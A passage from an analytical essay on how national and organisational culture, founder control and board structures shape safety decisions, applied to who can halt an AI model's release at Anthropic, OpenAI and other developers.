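Noort, Reader and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between national culture and safety culture*, found that among 13,616 air traffic employees in 21 European countries, those in countries with stronger uncertainty avoidance reported a poorer safety culture. The researchers suggested that anxiety about risk, reliance on protocols, worries about reporting incidents, and less openness to other people's views might explain this. The result is consistent with these explanations but doesn't show which of them is correct.

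The two papers almost certainly draw on the same survey. Their samples differ by only 43 people, and they share three authors. LSE, the London university where Tom Reader works, credits both the finding on uncertainty avoidance and the one on challenging authority to research with 13,000 employees in 21 air traffic centres. The papers therefore should not count as independent confirmation that national culture affects safety culture.

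The shared sample also makes it hard to separate the effects of power distance and uncertainty avoidance. More than 13,000 people answered the questions, but Hofstede's index gives each country a single score, so a comparison of national scores has only 21 data points. In Europe the two scores also tend to rise together. *Culture and Plane Crashes* (Enomoto and Geisler, 2017) reprints Hofstede's scores for 68 countries, of which 21 are European, though not necessarily the same 21. Across those European countries, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Denmark is low on both and Romania is high on both, so if Romanian controllers report a worse safety culture than Danish ones, either dimension could be responsible, as could national wealth or the state of the equipment.

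Noort and colleagues proposed adjusting each organisation's score for its country's uncertainty avoidance, so that providers in countries like Greece would not always come out badly in international comparisons. That is fair if the purpose is to find out which managers do well in their circumstances, but it could mislead a regulator who wants to know whether an organisation is safe. If high uncertainty avoidance does make people hide incidents, the adjusted score would understate the resulting danger.

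A more basic question about safety culture surveys is whether a good score indicates a safer organisation. Reader, Noort and colleagues, in *Safety sans Frontières*, examined whether their questionnaire measured safety culture reliably in 17 countries from four culturally distinct regions, using data from 5,176 controllers and 1,230 managers. The results supported using one model of safety culture throughout, but consistent measurement does not establish that scores predict accidents. Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker (2022), in *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes*, studied a popular kind of assessment that places organisations on a ladder of increasingly mature safety cultures. They reported that better ratings went with worse outcomes. One possible reason is that people in an organisation with a poor safety culture have learned to give the answers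 their superiors want.

### Power distance and plane crashes

Crash records, unlike surveys, aren't distorted by flattering answers. In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised the idea that deference causes plane crashes. He argued that a copilot from a country with high power distance may hint at a danger instead of stating it plainly, and the captain may miss the hint. Boeing had reported in 1993 that countries with high power distance had more accidents, but critics objected that such countries might also have worse runways, older aircraft or less training.

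Enomoto and Geisler tried to answer this objection with data on accidents in 68 countries between 1970 and 2012. They counted accidents that destroyed or substantially damaged an aircraft, excluding hijackings and attacks. They estimated how the number of accidents varied with the number of flights, income per person, winter weather and Hofstede's cultural scores, testing one score at a time. The table converts their estimates into the change in a country's accidents over the whole period associated with a score 10 points higher. Individualism is the emphasis a society places on personal achievement, and masculinity is Hofstede's term for competitiveness and assertiveness.

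| Hofstede score | Change in accidents for 10 more points | Statistically significant at the 5 per cent level |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 5.0 more | Yes |
| Individualism | 5.4 fewer | Yes |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.4 more | No |
| Masculinity | 1.6 fewer | No |

Flights and income also remained significant, but weather did not. The number of flights explained most of the differences between countries, and power distance mattered about as much as income. Enomoto and Geisler tested the cultural scores separately, and individualist countries usually have low power distance, so they could not tell whether individualism or power distance was responsible for the effect.

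The study's controls were weaker than they appear. It used income per person as a proxy for airport quality, maintenance and training, and described it as a good one. Yet among the countries with airport data, income's correlation was only 0.14 with investment and 0.05 with maintenance spending. The weather variable measured rain and snow in freezing months, so Indonesia and the United States both scored zero even though both have weather that can make flying difficult.

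The cultural scores had gaps too. Hofstede calculated one set of scores for the Arab countries as a group, so 11 countries in the data share the same power distance score of 80. Their accident rates range from 2.8 per million flights in Qatar to 135 in Sudan, a difference that the shared score cannot explain.

The model is also weak because it adds the same number of accidents for each point of power distance, whether a country has a hundred thousand flights or a hundred million. Malaysia has the highest power distance in the data, at 104, and Enomoto and Geisler's estimates imply roughly 70 accidents there, but it had five. Their study supports a modest association between power distance and crashes, but not a reliable estimate of its size.

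Cockpit recordings test Gladwell's proposal more directly. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (2021) examined transcripts from 172 accidents and found that crew members had spoken up about danger in all but two. How much they said varied with power distance and with how colleagues received their concerns. Training in cockpit communication seemed to help over the years, but only where power distance was low.

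The recordings all come from flights that ended in accidents. They exclude flights on which the captain acted on a warning and landed safely, so they cannot show how often speaking up works. They do show that speaking up is often not enough. Boisjoly and Thompson also spoke up at Thiokol, and the managers stopped listening. A company that trains its engineers to raise concerns may therefore gain little unless it also trains the people who hear those concerns.

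### What plant managers may decide without asking

A survey of attitudes cannot show who makes a particular decision. In *The Organization of Firms Across Countries*, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen measured delegation directly in almost 4,000 medium-sized manufacturing firms in 12 countries. In 2006 their interviewers telephoned plant managers and asked how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who decided on hiring, new products, and sales and marketing.

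The interviewers used open questions and pressed for details. If a manager said he made a decision but headquarters had to sign it off, they asked how often headquarters agreed. A manager whose headquarters had never refused scored 4 out of 5, and one whose headquarters agreed about 80 per cent of the time scored 3. Both managers had the same formal authority, so the difference in their scores reflected a difference in real authority. The managers did not know that the interviewers were scoring them, and the interviewers knew nothing about the firms' financial results.

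Bloom and colleagues expected trust to explain much of the variation. In their model, a chief executive has too little time to solve every problem, so plant managers learn to deal with common problems and pass rare ones up to her. If managers handle a share *F* of all problems, and do the right thing in a share λ (lambda) of those, the proportion of problems that the firm handles correctly is:

1 − *F*(1 − λ)

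With *F* at 0.8 and λ at 0.9, the firm gets 92 per cent of problems right. If λ falls to 0.6, for example because managers are more likely to take bribes, the firm gets only 68 per cent right. The chief executive then has reason to keep more decisions for herself. Lambda is similar to α in Aghion and Tirole's model, since in both models delegation becomes more attractive as the subordinate becomes more likely to do what the superior wants.

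The interviews supported this, though the effect was small. Bloom and colleagues measured trust by the percentage of people in a region who told the World Values Survey that most people can be trusted. A rise of 12 percentage points was associated with a 0.15 standard deviation increase in delegation (a standard deviation measures how widely firms differ). After they adjusted for country, industry, firm size, skills and other factors, the increase was about half as large. Trust had a clear effect only where the chief executive and plant manager worked at different sites. Where they shared a site, the chief executive could monitor the plant manager more easily, and the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

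This matters for AI developers, whose chief executives often work in the same building as the researchers. The model also assumes that the chief executive can solve any problem that reaches her. That may be reasonable for an unusual equipment purchase, but it is much less reasonable for the odd result in Heron's hacking test, where the rarest problem is also the one she is least able to judge without help.

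The study also found that countries whose plant managers had more autonomy tended to have lower power distance, with a correlation of −0.80 across the 12 countries. Hofstede's scores came from questions about attitudes, such as whether employees were afraid to disagree with their managers. Bloom and colleagues asked about actual decisions, in different firms, more than 30 years later. The close agreement suggests that Hofstede had measured real differences between countries.

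But differences between countries made up only about 15 per cent of the variation in delegation between firms. A correlation of 0.80 means that power distance accounts for 64 per cent of that 15 per cent, or roughly a tenth of the variation between firms. Some of the remaining variation is error. When different interviewers spoke to different managers in the same 72 firms, the two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.51. Even if half of all the measured variation were error, though, a firm's country would explain less than a third of the rest.

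### Uncertainty avoidance and written procedures

Evidence on the record-keeping half of the question is thinner, partly because researchers use "uncertainty avoidance" for different things. *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators* explains that Hofstede's index mostly reflects stress and discomfort with ambiguity, while the other leading measure, from the cross-country programme GLOBE, mostly reflects a preference for rules. The correlation between Hofstede's scores and GLOBE's measure of values is only 0.28, so each accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. A country can be anxious without being especially attached to rules, or the reverse, and the same could be true of an AI developer.

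The most relevant study of behaviour, *The Impact of Cultural Dimensions and Supervisory Leadership on Safety Climate*, reports that oil and gas workers with high uncertainty avoidance followed safety protocols strictly but resisted changes in policy, while those with low uncertainty avoidance adapted more easily. One would expect the same at the developer with 200 pages of test procedures, where staff would run every test on the list but might object when the engineer asked for a new one.

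The study also claims that employees from cultures with high power distance were 39.35 per cent less likely to report safety concerns. That figure probably rests on a mistake. The estimated effect was −0.500, and 39.35 per cent equals 1 − *e*^(−0.5), where *e* is about 2.718. This formula is a standard way to interpret some statistical models of how often events happen, but it does not generally apply to the kind of model used here, which estimates how strongly scores on different scales move together. The result supports the claim that power distance discourages reporting, but the percentage is probably unreliable.

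Other findings on uncertainty avoidance are mixed. Noort and colleagues linked it to a poorer safety culture, but Enomoto and Geisler found no effect on crashes. *The relationship of Value dimensions in Turk Society with fatalistic tendencies* describes an earlier study by Kathryn Mearns and Steven Yule, in which masculinity and power distance were the only Hofstede dimensions that significantly predicted risk-taking at work. The evidence does not show that people who dislike uncertainty are safer, even if they follow procedures more closely.

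Workers can also follow a procedure without keeping a good decision record, for example by ticking every box on a form that has no space for objections. These studies relied on questionnaires and accident counts, so they cannot link uncertainty avoidance to decision records. To do that, researchers would have to read the records and see whether people wrote down what they did not know.

### Why national scores cannot tell AI developers apart

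OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so both would receive the American scores on Hofstede's scales. Those scores cannot explain any difference in how the two companies make release decisions. Google DeepMind, based in London, would receive Britain's slightly lower scores, 35 on both scales, but that difference gives little basis for predicting how its test engineers treat an odd result.

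Many employees of these companies also grew up in other countries. Averaging their national scores would be unreliable, because Hofstede's index describes differences between countries, and people within a country vary widely. Those who choose to move abroad and work on AI are unlikely to be typical of people from their home country. Bloom and colleagues also found that multinationals' foreign plants tended to resemble the parent company's home country in how much they delegated, even when all the managers were local. The London office of a Californian AI developer may therefore follow Californian practice in how much it delegates.

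Some critics doubt that the scores describe countries well either. The scores come from Hofstede's surveys of IBM employees, which ran from 1967 to 1973. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* describes how he asked employees in up to 67 countries about job satisfaction, stress, preferred types of manager and personal background, then picked the questions that best distinguished the countries. He reasoned that IBM's employees shared a company culture and that he could match them by occupation, so any remaining differences had to come from nationality.

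Brendan McSweeney criticised this reasoning in *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and Their Consequences* (2002). He saw no reason to assume that IBM had a single culture worldwide, or that its employees represented their countries. Some samples were also tiny. Hofstede had 117,000 questionnaires in total, but the two survey rounds in Pakistan covered only 37 and 70 people.

Hofstede replied the same year in *Dimensions Do Not Exist*. He said that he had measured differences between countries, which requires only similar groups from each country, not representative samples, and that IBM's subsidiaries supplied unusually well-matched groups. He also pointed out that other researchers had found that his scores correlated with many outside measures. Bloom and colleagues' results support him on that point, at least for power distance in 12 countries. But his defence applies only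 to comparisons between countries.

For *Measuring Organizational Cultures* (1990), Hofstede, Bram Neuijen, Denise Daval Ohayv and Geert Sanders interviewed about 180 people in Danish and Dutch organisations, then surveyed about 1,300. The answers were Hofstede's evidence that organisations differ mainly in practices, because people's values depended more on their nationality, age and education than on where they worked.

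Several of the practices that varied bear on safety-critical decisions. In some units, people said that groups or committees made the important decisions, while in others individuals made them. Staff in some units felt comfortable in unfamiliar situations and treated each day as a new challenge, while those in others said they avoided risk and that every day was much the same. These differences resemble power distance and uncertainty avoidance, but they describe what people do at work. Hofstede and his colleagues concluded that founders' values reach ordinary employees as practices. For example, the staff of a founder who loves argument may learn to start meetings with objections without necessarily sharing her love of it.

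The sample covered only two small countries, both with low power distance, and no organisation in it made anything like Heron. The particular dimensions may not apply to AI developers, but researchers could use the same method there, asking about practices and comparing organisational units without using nationality as a substitute.

### What a survey of AI developers would measure

A useful survey would ask about specific recent events. Most people at an AI company would agree that "we take safety seriously", so researchers would learn little from asking. If asked who decided what the last surprising test result meant, employees would give differing answers that researchers could check. Bloom and colleagues' follow-up question about how often headquarters refuses would work equally well for a committee that reviews releases.

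The table gives one question for each feature that matters most, along with evidence that could confirm or contradict the answer.

| Feature | Question for staff | Evidence to compare with the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Real authority | When a test result was last unclear, who decided what it meant? | Edits and approvals in the test records |
| Voice and listening | When you last raised a safety concern, what did the person you told do next? | What became of concerns that staff logged |
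| Tolerance of uncertainty | Could you tell the release committee that you do not know whether a model is safe? | Whether decision records state what was unknown |
| Use of rules | When did your team last change a test because something surprised it? | Past versions of test procedures, and waivers |
| Founder influence | Has a founder's known preference ever changed a recommendation before the committee saw it? | Successive drafts of recommendations |

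Questions about tolerance of uncertainty should be separate from questions about the use of rules, because the two measures of uncertainty avoidance overlap little. A team may follow every rule and still be afraid to say "I don't know". Whether people speak up and whether others listen also need separate answers, since the cockpit recordings show that people can speak up without effect.

The questionnaire would need to define "safety", because one employee may take it to mean stopping a chatbot from insulting customers and another may think of keeping Heron from helping someone make a biological weapon. Both could rate the company's safety culture at 4 out of 5 and mean different things. Researchers would have to test the wording with engineers, security staff and product managers before comparing their answers, much as Reader's group checked its questionnaire across countries.

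The results should show each rank separately. An average could look healthy because managers are pleased, and Tear and colleagues found this pattern to be strongest where power distance was high. Researchers would also do better to compare teams than companies, because with five companies, almost any difference in culture will match some difference in outcomes by chance. If they had a hundred teams, they could test whether teams whose managers listen report more odd results, and whether those teams' waivers are easier to justify later.

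Survey answers would be hard to keep confidential. In a biosecurity team of six, a senior manager could probably work out who gave the one unfavourable answer. People who are afraid to speak up in a meeting may be just as afraid to do so in a questionnaire, so the teams with the worst problems could have the best scores. An outside body could collect the answers, withhold results for very small teams and compare the rest with the company's records. Without those records, it could not distinguish a team with no concerns from one that had stopped reporting them.

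No one appears to have published a survey of this kind from inside the leading AI developers. Companies may have run their own, but outsiders cannot use private results to compare developers. Individual employees' accounts of speaking up can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is among colleagues who have said nothing.

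## How founders keep, share or lose the final say

Schein explained how founders' values turn into the everyday practices that Hofstede and his colleagues studied. In *Organizational Culture and Leadership* he listed six ways leaders embed their assumptions in a company: what they regularly pay attention to and measure, how they react to crises, where they spend money, what they teach by example, whom they reward, and whom they hire, promote or dismiss.

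Schein treated charters, organisation charts and mission statements as secondary, because they change behaviour only when they match what the leader does. Suppose the founder of Heron's developer opens every weekly meeting by asking about the launch date, and asks about test results only after something has gone wrong. Her staff will come prepared to discuss the date, whatever safety commitments the company's charter contains.

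Schein thought the lessons of a crisis were especially lasting, because people remember what they learn while anxious. He told a story about Thomas Watson Jr, who ran IBM after his father. A young executive whose decisions had cost the company several million dollars expected to be fired, but Watson told him that IBM had just spent the money on educating him. Anyone who heard the story learned that it was safe to admit an expensive mistake. If the founder of Heron's developer fired an engineer for delaying a launch over a false alarm, the next engineer with an odd test result would learn to keep quiet.

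### Founders' first employment models

Schein knew a few founders well from his consulting work, but a few cases cannot show how long a founder's early choices last. James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied that question in the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began in the mid-1990s and followed nearly 200 young technology companies in Silicon Valley. The researchers asked founders how they had originally pictured the company's relationship with its employees. Most answers fitted, or nearly fitted, one of five models.

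| Model | Why employees stay | Whom the founder hires | What controls their work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with specific skills | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | People who fit its values | Colleagues and shared culture |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with specific skills | Formal rules |
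| Autocracy | Pay | People with specific skills | The boss's orders |

*Building the Iron Cage* (1999) found that companies whose founders had begun with the bureaucracy model later employed more managers and administrators, relative to other staff, than otherwise similar companies, especially those that had begun with the commitment model. *Labor Pains* (2001), a later paper from the project, found that changing the model increased staff turnover, mostly among the longest-serving employees. A founder who replaces the first model may therefore lose the people who know the company best.

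The project did not study safety-critical decisions, and founders described their original models from memory. Still, its results suggest that a company relying on shared values instead of managers may have few people whose job is to check decisions or keep a record of them. The company may not notice the problem while everyone agrees.

Anthropic describes itself in terms close to the commitment model. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the prospectus for its 2026 share listing claimed "a culture that promotes a low-ego, truth-seeking environment" as an advantage. Schein would have called this an espoused value. Better evidence of the company's culture would be what happened to the last employee whose findings delayed a release.

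### Trading control for money

Founders often run their companies for only a short time, but their habits can last longer. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups for *The Founder's Dilemma* (2008). Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. Most of those who gave up the job did so under pressure from investors, who had received board seats in return for their money.

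Wasserman later estimated how much less start-ups were worth when their founders refused that trade. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom* (2017), he studied 6,130 start-ups and counted two levels of founder control, the chief executive's job and control of the board. Each level that founders kept was associated with a valuation 17 to 22 per cent lower. At 20 per cent per level, a start-up worth $100 million without founder control would be worth about $64 million if its founder kept both. The estimate does not prove that founder control caused the lower valuations, because investors may have had little interest in weaker companies, whose founders then never had to give up control.

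Founders of sought-after companies often avoid the trade by issuing shares with unequal votes. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Since 1980, technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. As with Wasserman's estimate, cause and effect are hard to separate, since founders can demand more votes when investors are already competing to buy.

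### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the general shareholder vote through the largest listing on record. The company raised $81.3 billion in the offering, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed that October, sets out five classes of share. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders, holds the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the single Class T share, which its trustees use to elect and remove a majority of the directors.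 Neither the Class F nor the Class T share pays its holder anything.

Each continuing co-founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. While all seven remain, four can direct its votes, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, need two more founders to agree with them. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, leaving the decision to public shareholders. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

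The trustees elect four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide the other three seats, two of which belong to the Amodeis. The founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to choose the trustees' four directors, so the two groups' powers cannot be added together as shares of one vote.

Anthropic created the trust in 2023, and its influence has grown. In December 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reported that the trust chose one of the company's five directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trustees have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against the stockholders'. However, they depend on the company for much of what they know about it, and the founders helped select the first trustees. Lichtenberg lists one empty seat and four trustees in office in October 2026: the head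 of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Their experience would help them judge a chief executive or a budget, but they would need advice to interpret the odd result in Heron's hacking test.

### Who could overrule a release at Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic's managers approve a model like Heron and one trustee believes it is dangerous. She cannot block the release herself and has to work through the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, under the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management and strategy. According to NDTV Profit, they also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

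She could first take her concern to a director. The board has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is a founder. They could raise the matter with the full board, which under Delaware law directs the company's business and can replace its chief executive. If the three directors elected by the founders opposed a halt, it would need the votes of all four of the trustees' directors.

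If one of the four refused, the trustees could remove that director and elect someone else. The new board could then meet and order management to stop. Each step is within the trustees' or the directors' powers, but together they might take days or weeks. That may be fast enough to prevent a planned release, but it is slow if the model is already running and users have found a way around its safeguards.

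The board might also leave the question to management. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the company's prospectus does not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told him he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board. A director who wants to intervene may therefore first have to argue that the decision belongs to the board.

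The founders could not reverse a halt with their 50.1 per cent of the vote alone, because that vote does not remove the trustees' directors. However, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described terms under which a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (AI Lab Watch) objected that outsiders could not tell how strong the trust was, because Anthropic had not published the details.

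The listing added employees other than the founders to this arrangement. They receive Class E shares, which carry votes on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the outcome of a lasting conflict between founders and trustees would depend on the employees, and the trustees would have good reason to explain a halt to the employees early.

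Ordinary shareholders have the weakest position because they cannot outvote the founders or the trustees, though they can sell their shares or sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Delaware's statute lets investors in a listed company sue to enforce that duty if together they hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares would be enough. Someone harmed by a model has no such right unless they also own shares. Judges also give wide latitude to directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest.

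Once the founders leave and the Class F share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, so shareholders will elect only part of the board each year. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, but doubts it is the right kind of body to judge AI safety.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman, the company's co-founder and chief executive. The directors governed a non-profit organisation that controlled the commercial company, and they had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* notes that Altman had helped to design this structure. He had no special class of shares to protect his position.

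On 17 November 2023, four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Helen Toner and Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and, like Altman, a co-founder. Four days later OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four, only D'Angelo kept his seat.

The board's only public reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In her account, the directors could no longer oversee the company because they could not trust what Altman told them.

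OpenAI later commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale, which found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about product safety, had prompted the dismissal. Toner's account is compatible with that finding, since inaccurate information about safety can destroy trust even when nobody is disputing a particular release. According to OpenAI's summary, the reviewers also found that the board had acted within its discretion but hastily, without warning important stakeholders, completing a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

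Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job and was prepared to hire them too. The letter called the directors unfit to oversee the company and complained that they had supplied no written evidence for their allegations. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in dismissing Altman. The employees held equity in OpenAI, which was valued at more than $80 billion, and stood to lose much of that equity's value if the company collapsed.

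Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and built products on its models, yet it had no seat on the board and learned of Sam Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. It wanted the technology to keep improving and the people who made it to stay together. OpenAI's venture capital investors wanted to protect their stakes. None of these investors could vote the directors out, but Microsoft could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff, which made their threat to leave believable.

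The directors had formal authority over Altman's job, but they could not make several hundred researchers work for his successor. If the company had lost its staff, the non-profit that owned it would have had little left to govern. Altman's influence as a founder came from loyalty, reputation and his relations with investors rather than from owning shares.

The board might have done better if it had compiled a decision record with the evidence and Altman's replies, and shown at least part of it to senior staff before acting. Some employees would still have sided with Altman because of their equity. Others might have accepted a dismissal they understood, but the directors gave them little to weigh against their confidence in him.

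The case is weaker evidence about decisions to stop a model. Employees would accept a two-week delay to Heron much more readily than the replacement of the leader who hired many of them, and few would resign over a delay. The danger arises if the chief executive ignores the board's order, because the board's last remedy is then dismissal, and the 2023 dismissal lasted four days.

TIME reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, assured worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at his company. TheWrap quotes a spokesperson as saying that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee. The trustees cannot do this themselves, but the directors they elect now form a majority of the board and could. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar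 crisis there. Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave, and if the seven founders left together, they would probably be even harder to replace than Altman.

### OpenAI after the restructuring

In October 2025, OpenAI's commercial arm became a public benefit corporation under the OpenAI Foundation, the renamed non-profit. Stokel-Walker reports that the foundation holds 26 per cent of the shares and can appoint and remove all the company's directors. An agreement with California's attorney general also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee explicit authority to halt a release, even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

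The committee's power is clearer than anything in Anthropic's arrangements. Its members can act without first persuading a majority of the company's directors, and they can act on a danger that no threshold covers, such as the odd result in Heron's test. Management, including Altman, still makes the ordinary release decision under the company's rules.

It is harder to say how independently the committee would act. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. Fortune also reports that Altman selected the current board, and that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board. A director on both boards could be asked to approve a launch plan and later to halt the same launch. OpenAI has partly addressed this overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's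 board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

Fried also questions whether such guardians help at all. He argues that OpenAI's directors harmed investors in 2023 and set back the mission they were protecting. In his view, a failed intervention can be worse than none, because it discredits the people who made it and strengthens the chief executive. The argument depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Still, it suggests that a safety committee should use its power on smaller questions before a large one arises, so that staff come to see a halt as normal.

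### Musk, Zuckerberg and Alphabet's founders

At other leading developers, power rests with fewer people or further from the researchers. SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, listed its shares that June. According to The Straits Times, the listing concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic's structure spreads it among seven people. If one person's votes decide who sits on a board, a director who wants to halt a release against that person's wishes must expect to lose their seat.

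Mark Zuckerberg is in a similar position at Meta. His shares carry ten votes each, so he has about 61 per cent of the votes with roughly an eighth of the shares. Other shareholders can propose a policy and argue for it at the annual meeting, but they cannot pass it without him.

Google DeepMind's founders made the trade that Wasserman described when they sold their company to Google in 2014, gaining money and computing power. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they had spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, still runs the laboratory, but he answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes, so they could replace the board that oversees Pichai, though neither runs the company day to day.

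| Developer | Who controls the board | What founders hold | Who could overrule management on a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trustees elect four of seven directors | 50.1% of general votes, shared by seven founders | A board majority |
| OpenAI | The foundation appoints and removes all directors | The chief executive's job and personal influence | The foundation's safety committee, or the board |
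| SpaceX and xAI | Musk | Concentrated voting power | Musk, or directors who depend on his votes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | About 61% of votes | Zuckerberg, or directors who depend on his votes |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | Just over half of Alphabet's votes, none through DeepMind | Alphabet's chief executive or board |

The last column shows legal powers. It cannot show whether anyone would use them, or would hear of a problem in time.

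### When a founder's control helps safety

Founders with secure votes can accept a loss that other shareholders would reject. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. As examples of restraint, it cited its decisions to limit access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and not to develop image and video generators. The second decision also saved computing power for other work, so it may have cost less than it appears. Anthropic made both decisions before it had public shareholders, so they do not show how the founders would act if the share price were falling.

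The personal finances of Anthropic's founders suggest that they could afford to resist pressure to release a model. Financial Express lists an average of about 243 million Class A shares per founder, including some options and shares not yet received, worth about $20 billion at $83 a share. The founders have pledged 80 per cent of this to charity, which leaves about $4 billion each. If halting a model cut the share price by a tenth, each founder would lose about $2 billion on paper, but only about $400 million of the money they intend to keep. An investment fund that had put most of its clients' savings into Anthropic might press much harder for a release.

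A founder who can outvote shareholders must still consider whether the company can pay its suppliers. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has promised to spend about $895 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. Its cash and short-term investments of $132 billion would cover the first year, but a long halt that cut revenue would soon make the rest hard to pay.

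The protection also helps only if founders want to use it for safety. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will not slow the development of advanced AI on its own and expects the rest of the industry to do the same. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would not bend to "either business or political pressure". His promise would be easier to check if Anthropic also said who decides when safety requires such pacing.

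### When nobody can overrule the founder

A founder with voting control can overrule investors whether they want a faster release or a safer one. Shareholder activists raised children's safety at Meta's annual meetings for years, but the company resisted them and they could not outvote Zuckerberg. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. The settlement does not prove that the activists were right about every proposal, or that a different owner would have listened.

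This weakness is predictable from Fama and Jensen's reasoning when the people in charge do not bear the full financial consequences of their decisions. Lichtenberg calculates that Anthropic's founders could keep their say over the controlling vote after giving away 98 per cent of their shares. They would then bear little of the financial cost of either a bad decision or a cautious one.

Seven founders are a better check than one if they sometimes disagree. Anthropic's seven all worked at OpenAI, left to start the company together and have stayed united for five years. Two of them are siblings. People with so much in common may miss the same danger, and on Schein's theory they are likely to have hired and promoted staff who think as they do. The trust is meant to bring in people with a different view, so it matters who selects the trustees and who briefs them.

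A company can protect its founders from investor pressure and still let someone stop them. It could leave the founders' votes in place and give an outside body the same power as the flight-deck sailor, who can halt a launch but not order one. Investors would gain nothing from that power, because it could only slow the company down. The founders would lose only the ability to proceed over a safety objection. OpenAI's safety committee has roughly this power on paper. At Heron's developer, this arrangement would help only if such a committee heard about the engineer's odd result before the launch and the staff were willing to stop when told to.

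## What AI developers' written rules say about who decides

OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it comes last in a decision process that begins with the company's own testers. Leading developers' frontier safety frameworks describe such processes in varying detail. These documents establish who has formal authority and show which decisions a company planned for and which it left open.

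### OpenAI's chain, from test result to release

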